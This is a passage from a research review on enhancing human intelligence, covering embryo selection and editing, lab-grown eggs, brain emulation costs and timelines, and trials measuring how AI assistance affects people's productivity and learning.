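So 50 points is a fair central estimate, though published sibling data support 33 equally well. All these figures assume that effects keep adding up far outside the range found in people today, and that the markers stay linked to the variants that affect intelligence. Chromosomes exchange pieces at every meiosis, so after many rounds some markers would no longer be linked to those variants, and the last few standard deviations would add less than the first.

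Even a gain of 50 IQ points would put the average selected child only 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, short of tsvibt's goal of many people at seven. The children's IQs would still vary widely, so about one in 20,000 would reach seven, compared with one in 780 billion without selection. Raising the average to seven would take about 20 standard deviations of selection with the same score. Better data would reduce that to ten if it produced a score that explained half the variance.

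### Lab-grown eggs and sperm

All these forms of repeated selection depend on making eggs and sperm, or something close to them, from ordinary cells. This works in mice. In 2016 Orie Hikabe, Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan turned cells from the tails of adult mice into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups. In 2023 Hayashi's group made eggs from the cells of male mice. Seven of the 630 embryos they transferred became pups, a success rate of about 1% that would be unacceptable in people.

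Researchers have completed only some of the steps needed to grow eggs from human cells. In 2018 Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto grew very early precursors of human eggs in about four months. In 2024 the group reported multiplying such precursors more than ten-billion-fold. A Harvard group then brought human stem cells into the early stages of meiosis in about two weeks, but the cells did not complete it. Speed matters for repeated selection because ten rounds of four months or more would take several years.

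The missing step is to grow a human cell that completes meiosis and carries the right chemical marks on its DNA. These epigenetic marks control which genes a cell uses. Developing eggs and sperm erase their existing marks and write new ones. The new marks differ between eggs and sperm, so an embryo uses only the mother's copy of some genes and only the father's copy of others. Mistakes can cause miscarriage or serious disease. The Kyoto precursors erased most of the old marks, but nobody has shown that lab-grown human cells can write a complete new set. tsvibt considers this the main bottleneck for every strong genetic method.

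In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon tried a shortcut to making eggs from skin cells. They removed the DNA from donated eggs, replaced it with skin-cell nuclei, and induced the eggs to discard half of the chromosomes. They fertilised the resulting 82 eggs. About 9% developed for six days, and all of these embryos had the wrong chromosomes. The method could one day help women who have no eggs. It would do little for embryo selection even if it worked perfectly, because each attempt uses up a donated egg.

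The researchers' dates refer to different stages. In July 2025 Hayashi told the *Guardian* that his laboratory was about seven years from making human eggs or sperm, which implies a first demonstration in about 2032. Mitalipov's group expected to need at least a decade before it could begin clinical trials. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put repeated selection more than ten years away and possibly decades, noting that stem-cell research has no steady trend to extrapolate, unlike the falling price of reading DNA. Hayashi's date seems plausible given how far the precursors have come since 2018. But making a human egg would not show that it was safe to use, and regulators would probably want to see healthy monkeys, and then healthy children, before anyone repeated the process ten times.

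### Editing embryos

Editing would change the variants directly, whereas selection depends on chance to combine them. The usual tool, CRISPR, uses a guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not match the natural variant he was trying to copy, and they differed between cells. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group in New York found that cutting one gene in human embryos often caused the loss of a large part or all of the chromosome. Newer editors change single letters without cutting through both strands of DNA, which should reduce this damage.

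Raising intelligence would take many edits. In Hsu's simplified model, each variant is worth about half an IQ point, so a gain of 45 points would require nearly a hundred edits at the right places. In *Nature* in January 2025, Peter Visscher, Christopher Gyngell and colleagues modelled smaller-scale editing for disease, but not for intelligence. They calculated that changing about ten well-chosen variants per disease could greatly reduce the risk of conditions such as coronary disease and schizophrenia, and they expected such editing to become feasible within three decades.

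In the same issue, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing for this purpose unsafe and unproven. For most variants in a genetic score, nobody knows whether the variant itself causes the effect or only sits near the one that does. A variant that lowers the risk of one disease can raise the risk of another. Editing would also create combinations of variants that no living person has, so the predicted benefits are extrapolations. All three objections are stronger for intelligence, which involves more variants with smaller effects. Visscher and colleagues conceded that their proposal was speculative. The disagreement is mostly about how useful such calculations are before the biology is worked out.

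Animal work shows that many edits are possible when they can be made outside an embryo. In 2025 the company Colossal announced three wolf pups with 20 edits, meant to make them resemble the extinct dire wolf. Its scientists edited wolf cells in a dish, checked them, and then cloned the successful ones. In cloning, the egg has to reset the cell's old epigenetic marks, and this usually goes wrong. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by this method, in 2018, 79 embryos led to two live births. Deriving eggs or sperm from the edited cells would be safer, but this can't yet be done in humans. Large-scale editing therefore depends on the same advance as repeated selection.

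Companies that sell embryo scores do not expect editing soon. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away" (SynBioBeta, *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*). He has a commercial reason to say so, but the laboratory results support him.

### Editing adult brains

Gene editing that worked in adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. The main proposal is the 2023 essay "Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible", which tsvibt cites. It would insert the same variants as embryo editing, but into the neurons of a living brain.

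Getting the editor into those neurons is the hardest part. A laboratory can edit a single embryo cell directly, but an adult brain has billions of neurons behind a barrier that keeps out most large molecules in the blood. The editor must reach a large share of these neurons and make many different changes in each. Doctors usually deliver such treatments inside harmless viruses, but each virus holds only about 4,700 letters of DNA, fewer than the most versatile editors need, so scientists must split the editor between two. The immune system also learns to attack the virus after the first dose, which makes it hard to add more edits later. Tiny fat particles can carry larger loads and be given repeatedly, but most of them end up in the liver when injected into the blood. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia used such particles to treat a baby with a rare liver disease, using an editor they had designed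 for him within months.

In 2025, David Liu and colleagues injected a gene editor directly into the brains of newborn mice to correct a mutation that causes a severe childhood brain disorder, and repaired up to about half of the copies in the cortex. This correction needed only a single edit, whereas enhancement might need a hundred edits per cell, and an adult human brain is several thousand times heavier than a mouse's.

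Even with perfect delivery, editing an adult's brain cells would raise intelligence less than editing an embryo, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. Editors also damage some of the DNA they touch, and the brain mostly doesn't replace neurons that die. tsvibt's optimistic upper estimate is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which is far more than any drug has achieved. No experiment supports this estimate, and nobody has tested whether such edits make even an adult mouse learn faster.

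### The law, and the companies that want to edit

Embryo scoring and embryo editing are regulated very differently. In the United States, no federal law specifically restricts scoring embryos for intelligence. The advertising watchdog can only make recommendations, and the medical society's advice does not bind clinics. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions on an approved list, so they are not allowed to rank them by IQ. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients had got around this rule by requesting their embryos' raw data and sending it to Herasight. According to the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*, no Australian company offers such tests.

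Almost every country with rules on the subject forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. China sent He Jiankui to prison for three years and later wrote a ban into its criminal law. In the United States, Congress added a clause to the budget at the end of 2015 that forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application for a trial with edited embryos. Congress has renewed the clause since, but could end the ban by leaving it out of a single budget. Editing adult cells falls under the ordinary rules for gene therapy, which allow trials for diseases but have no category for enhancing healthy people.

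Many scientists want a longer pause on making edited babies. In 2019 a group that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, called for an initial worldwide moratorium of about five years. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, until 2035.

Several companies with the opposite aim started at about the same time. Preventive, led by the CRISPR researcher Lucas Harrington, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $30 million to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, said it would start with serious inherited diseases. Both plans involve correcting one harmful gene, where the cause of the disease is known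 and a single edit may be enough. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, has reportedly considered trials in Honduras, where the rules may be looser. If one of them succeeds, it will show that an edited embryo can become a healthy child, but a large gain in intelligence would still require about a hundred more edits.

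## Laboratory work and engineering estimates for brain emulation

An edited embryo would need more than two decades to become a working scientist, but an emulation of an adult scientist's brain could start work as soon as it ran properly. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's nervous system, not even a worm's. Mapping brains has become much faster and cheaper, and biologists now have complete wiring diagrams of the fruit fly. They know far less about how the connections work and how they change when an animal learns.

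### Scanning the wiring and learning the rules

Besides a connectome, an emulation needs the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs and how synapses, the points where one neuron passes signals to another, form, strengthen, weaken and disappear. Each brain needs its own scan because wiring differs from person to person, but the rules are probably much the same in everyone, so scientists might have to discover them only once.

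The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. An emulation of her brain would remember the event if she did.

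### How an emulation could be better than the original

A perfect copy of a brain running at normal speed would get the same IQ score as the original. Any improvement would have to come from running the copy faster, making more copies or modifying it. Andregg (2026), who runs the start-up Eon Systems, makes the case for speed and modification in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. He argues that an emulated person could keep up with AI because transistors are "a billion times faster than neurons".

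A simulated brain spends most of its time passing messages between chips, so transistor speed is a poor guide to how fast it will run. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far, a 2024 simulation in which researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the chips also used for AI. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse scan of one team member's brain.

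Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest possible neurons. At a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. Unless chips become much cheaper, running the first emulations will cost far more than employing the people they copy.

Copying would increase the number of very able minds without making any of them more able. A thousand copies of someone with an IQ of 160 could divide up a problem, but if it needs an insight that no one at that level could have, they might all get stuck at the same point. For tsvibt's purpose, copying would help most if there were already someone seven standard deviations above the mean to copy.

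Engineers could go further by adding neurons to an emulation or connecting its distant regions, and they could restore a saved copy if a change did harm. They would still need to know which changes improve reasoning, which designers of brain implants don't know either. Trial and error would be much quicker in emulations than in living patients, but some failed versions might suffer.

### Worms, flies, fish and mice

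The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete connectome in 1986, pieced together from five worms. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the attempts. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The researchers did not know the real properties of the worm's neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. OpenWorm, a larger collaboration that began in 2011, made little progress in its second decade because it lacked data.

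White's map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how much input makes each one fire. Researchers have to record living neurons to measure these properties. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still. They cover less than a third in a worm that is free to crawl, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The worm's history is good evidence that a connectome is not enough, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible.

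Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Software traced the neurons through the images, and people checked the results, which took 33 person-years for the first version according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned this map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same properties. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by one constant, which the researchers chose by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, the neurons that extend the proboscis also fired, as happens in a real fly.

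It is impressive that such a crude model works at all, but most of the model brain was silent during the test, and the model does not fly, court or learn. Mineault also points out that wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what their circuits do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Success with flies may therefore lead us to overestimate how much a connectome alone would reveal about a person.

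In 2026, two new maps added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Teams led from Harvard and Princeton published one in June, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the other in September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that this second map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest complete map so far by number of neurons. With the nerve cord included, modellers can follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

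The first vertebrate to be emulated may be the larval zebrafish, which is transparent enough for researchers to image activity throughout its brain. A collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Modellers need data on both activity and wiring from the same animal, and such data are very rare. Google has released a preliminary version of the dataset.

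Researchers have mapped only part of the mouse brain. The best-known map covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that it took more than 150 scientists over seven years. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, a successor programme aims eventually to map the whole mouse brain. The programme's target for 2028 is about a thirtieth of the brain. Working models also cover only parts of the mouse brain, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, according to the Allen Institute.

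### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Andregg announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The company had connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body, and he claimed 91% "behavior accuracy". He also listed serious limitations. The FlyWire map did not include the body, so Eon could not trace the neurons that drive the muscles. Instead, it used brain signals already known to accompany certain movements. The model's connections were also fixed, so the fly could not form long-term memories.

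According to the blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists wanted to see the data and asked how the model could control a body without a spinal cord. Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, objected in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded by connecting the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and training an artificial neural network to convert the worm's neural activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the trained network must have supplied most of the skill. A model can therefore behave like an animal without working the way the animal does, in which case it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

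The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* thought the challenge to Eon was justified but the experiment wasn't rigorous enough. The researchers hadn't checked whether a randomly wired network would do as well, and one reviewer suggested that the worm's crawling circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm. Eon had also published too little about its method for anyone to say how closely the experiment resembled that method.

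A similar problem affected the demonstrations that spread online after the male connectome came out in September, including a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault found that the Beat Saber fly was trained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. He considers it an unsolved research problem to run a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome.

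Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would be by early 2028. The American programme hopes to have mapped a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then, so Eon would have to map the rest itself or guess it.

### The cost of a scan

The time needed to scan a brain depends on its volume, the resolution of the image and the speed of the microscope. Each point in the image must be about 10 nanometres across to distinguish the thinnest nerve fibres. A millimetre spans 100,000 such points, so a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵, and a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. A fast electron microscope records about 200 million points a second, so scanning a mouse brain would take one machine 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, and twenty machines about four years.

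This agrees well with a 2023 Wellcome Trust report. According to Schons's summary, imaging a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years, produce 500 petabytes of data and cost $200–300 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so the same calculation gives 190,000 machine-years. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes, and at Wellcome's prices the imaging alone would cost roughly $500–700 billion.

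Expansion microscopy could reduce this cost. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and enlarges the tissue up to about twenty times. Light microscopes, which are much cheaper than electron microscopes, can then resolve the synapses. Dyes can also show which proteins each synapse contains, which electron microscopes mostly cannot. In 2025 a group in Austria used the method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, which is slower than electron microscopy. Other light microscopes are more than fifty times as fast, but their resolution is still too low.

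| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, 200 million points a second | 80 machine-years | 190,000 machine-years |
| Expansion microscopy at the 2025 speed | 370 machine-years | 890,000 machine-years |
| Expansion microscopy, 56 times faster | 7 machine-years | 16,000 machine-years |

If engineers can combine the higher speed with the necessary resolution, 16,000 microscopes at about $200,000 each could scan a human brain in a year for a little over $3 billion, plus staff and materials. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) compares the two methods and concludes that imaging a whole mouse brain may be possible in the near future, but that a human brain is a more distant goal.

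Software traces each neuron through the images, and people then correct its mistakes, which is more expensive than the imaging. Correction can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million years of full-time work. Wellcome estimated the cost at $7–21 billion. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts the human work by a factor of about 80, to about 17,500 years. With the same software, a human brain would still take more than 20 million years of work, so correction would have to become almost completely automatic.

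Schons reports that many experts expect this to happen soon. The non-profit E11 Bio (2024) makes neurons easier to tell apart by labelling each one with its own combination of proteins, which show up as different colours. It expects the method to make whole-brain maps at least 100 times cheaper.

Schons thinks these advances could reduce the cost of mapping a mouse connectome to about $100 million and the time to about five years. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years. The five-year schedule relies on methods that nobody has yet used together on a whole mammalian brain.

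Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, which is 1,000 times the cost of a mouse connectome. A human brain has roughly 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but imaging costs depend on volume, and the human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so the real cost could be more than twice as high.

### Why faster computers would not be enough

Every method of mapping all the synapses in a brain requires the brain to be dead. Technicians first preserve the tissue with chemicals. For electron microscopy, they cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick, which is more than 30,000 slices per millimetre. For expansion microscopy, they cut it into small blocks, soak them in gel, let the gel set and swell, and then stain them. Chemicals spread through tissue by diffusion, so a block twice as thick takes about four times as long to soak. With more staff and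 equipment, a laboratory could process many blocks at once, but each block would still need several days.

A human scan would therefore take at least weeks or months, which is short compared with the decades of work that remain. The delay matters more if the first attempt fails. Scanning destroys the brain, so if modellers later find they needed a protein nobody had stained, they have to start again with another brain. They would probably want to find such mistakes in several mouse brains before scanning a human one.

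Schons gives similar reasons for doubting that AI will greatly shorten the schedule. AI already does much of the tracing and could help choose experiments, but the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Speeding up one step would not speed up the others.

### How synapses change

Neurons respond to their inputs within thousandths of a second, and physiologists have had good equations for the electrical part of this response since the 1950s. They understand the slower changes much less well. A synapse can become stronger or weaker for a few seconds after a burst of activity. Over minutes and hours, learning produces longer-lasting changes, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. These slow changes depend on proteins, gene activity, hormones and sleep, and existing models leave out most of these factors.

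To find the rule for a synapse, researchers would ideally measure it in detail, let the animal learn something, and measure it again. They can follow small numbers of synapses in a living mouse, but a method that maps all of them can be used only once on each animal. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not behave as they do in a brain.

Recording neural activity would help, but it is also far short of the scale needed. In the 1980s, electrodes could follow about five neurons at 200 measurements a second each, or 1,000 measurements a second in total. Optical methods can now follow a million neurons at 20 measurements a second each, or 20 million a second in total. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would take 17 trillion measurements a second. Recording capacity has grown about 20,000-fold in 40 years and would have to grow another 860,000-fold.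 At the same average rate, that would take about 55 years, until the early 2080s.

Even this projection may be too optimistic, because light currently gives clear images only to a depth of about three-quarters of a millimetre, according to Asterisk. Schons hopes that researchers will learn to predict a neuron's activity from its shape and molecules, which they can study in dead tissue, though he calls the idea speculative. The 2080s date will not matter if this works, but otherwise a complete human connectome could exist for decades before anyone could run it properly.

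Small errors in the rules might have large effects. Midazolam, a sedative that doctors give before some medical procedures, mainly strengthens the response to one signalling chemical. Patients can often talk and follow instructions while sedated, yet remember nothing afterwards. An emulation with an error that had a similar effect might seem normal for several minutes but be unable to learn.

An emulation that could not learn, but was otherwise accurate, might still recognise a face, answer a question or take the next step in a proof. However, it would forget a conversation once the activity in its neurons died down. Its operators could restart it repeatedly with written notes, which might be enough for short tasks, but research usually requires learning new ideas over months or years. Running emulations faster and copying them would be much less useful if every copy had to start each day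 knowing only what the original knew.

### Dated estimates

In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million-dollar supercomputer could run a human brain in real time, depending on how much biological detail the emulation needs. Their estimates were about 2019 for simple neurons, 2033 for neurons with detailed electrical behaviour, and 2111 if the computer had to track individual molecules. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical detail was enough. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the necessary level of detail as unresolved.

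Sandberg later tried to combine the uncertainties in a computer simulation. Each run drew random values for factors such as the detail required and the rate of progress in computing and scanning, then calculated when the last requirement would be met. People often cite the 2008 roadmap for a 50% chance of human emulation by 2064. That attribution is doubtful, because the roadmap's dates depend on the level of detail, and a single probability fits the later simulation better. The figure itself is best treated as unconfirmed.

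Schons's estimate is the most recent and has the clearest conditions. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years, or roughly 2029 to 2034. If that succeeds, he suggests a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and gives a margin of error of ten additional years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which would put the human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

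The budget of tens of billions of dollars for the whole human project is also optimistic, because he calculates $100 billion for the connectome alone. Scanning would have to become much cheaper than his extrapolation suggests. The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for humans. It is reporting on the same project, and one of its researchers helped write the report, so its estimates are not independent support.

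Schons's date is also for a first demonstration of a generic human brain emulation. Researchers would probably have to combine data from many people, so he expects the first emulations to lack any particular person's memories and personality. Copying an outstanding mathematician would be a further step, and he gives no date for it.

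## Experiments with people who use AI

Brain emulation is probably decades away, but people already use AI for much of their mental work, and researchers can measure its effects. They can compare how well someone does with and without AI. They can check whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, which would show that the person still contributes something. They can also take the AI away to see whether any of the improvement remains, which would show that the person has become more able and didn't just have a good tool.

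Most of these experiments used models that their makers have since replaced. This matters most for findings that AI did not help, because a better model might help. Findings about how people behave when they rely on a machine will probably remain valid for longer.

### With AI and without it

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports. Those randomly assigned to use ChatGPT took about 40% less time than the others, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a similar trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then based on OpenAI's Codex model, took 56% less time.

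In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. According to a 2023 draft of the study, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks that suited the model, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On another task, which looked equally suitable but was beyond the model, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

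All these models are obsolete, and current ones would probably help more with the same tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most measured productivity gains were 15–50%, mainly from early tools. But the tasks were mostly short and well within the participants' abilities. Finishing a familiar job in three-quarters of the time lets a consultant do more work, but it doesn't show that she can solve a harder problem.

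The gains are less certain when experts work on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had an average of five years' experience on the software they were improving. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now out of date. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

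People's impressions are therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps them, and their estimates also depend on what they are asked. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* describes a survey in which people estimated that AI made them about three times as fast, but increased the value of their work only about two times. When asked how much of that value they could still produce without AI, their answers implied a gain of only 1.6 times. The researchers regarded even these figures as upper bounds.

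The research organisation METR, which ran the 2025 trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents that can write and test code by themselves. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

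METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. AI would have shown the largest gains on such tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. The slowdown found in 2025 is not good evidence about current tools, but no comparable trial has reliably measured how much they help.

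AI may help less with physical skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, all since replaced. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

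So few people succeeded in either group that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

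### The pair against the AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, about three times the overall effect of methylphenidate. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

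The result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better, working with AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental set-up:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
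| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People whose judgments of hotel reviews were barely better than chance could not tell when the AI was wrong, so they often replaced its correct answers with their own mistakes. If this explanation is right, people will have less to add as AI improves, because it will outperform them at more tasks.

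Most of the experiments are a poor guide to work with a modern chatbot. They tested older and more specialised systems, and about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. On tasks such as writing, a person and an AI together did better than either alone by 0.19 standard deviations, but the confidence interval (−0.09 to 0.48) included zero. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI different parts of the task in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to exclude any task that people alone or AI alone could not attempt. Strong amplification would probably involve such tasks, which only a person and an AI together could complete.

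Later studies with stronger models found that people often did not benefit from using AI that performed well on its own. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a larger trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in 2026, 1,298 members of the British public had to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources.

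Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and better models may ask more useful questions. The comparison also favours the AI because it received a complete written case, whereas a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. But the doctors also had the complete case and still gained little.

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines removed his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at choosing which positions each computer should examine.

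Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. People were therefore useful partners only for some years after machines overtook them. This period could last longer in research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth asking, whereas the rules of chess define what counts as winning.

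### After the AI is taken away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, one group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, and those with the hint version solved 127% more.

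Then the students took a test without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Hints had more than doubled performance during practice, but the students who received them scored about the same as the textbook group on the test. GPT-4 is obsolete and often made mistakes in mathematics, but students who copied a better model's answers would not necessarily learn any more.

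*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers, mostly junior, working with an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those with an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, now out of date, averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. They were not significantly faster either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that people who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

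The drop in unaided performance can appear within 15 minutes. In the first of three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which had the solutions ready. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. However, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI, so more of them remained in the AI group.

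In their second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, Liu and colleagues corrected this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%. This estimate is more trustworthy, and about as large as the average benefit of methylphenidate. The loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI.

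Missed practice mostly explains these results. People who worked through the problems improved or kept their skills, while people who copied the answers did not. Liu and colleagues think using AI also leads people to expect immediate answers and so give up sooner, but in the second experiment the difference in how often people skipped problems was not statistically significant.

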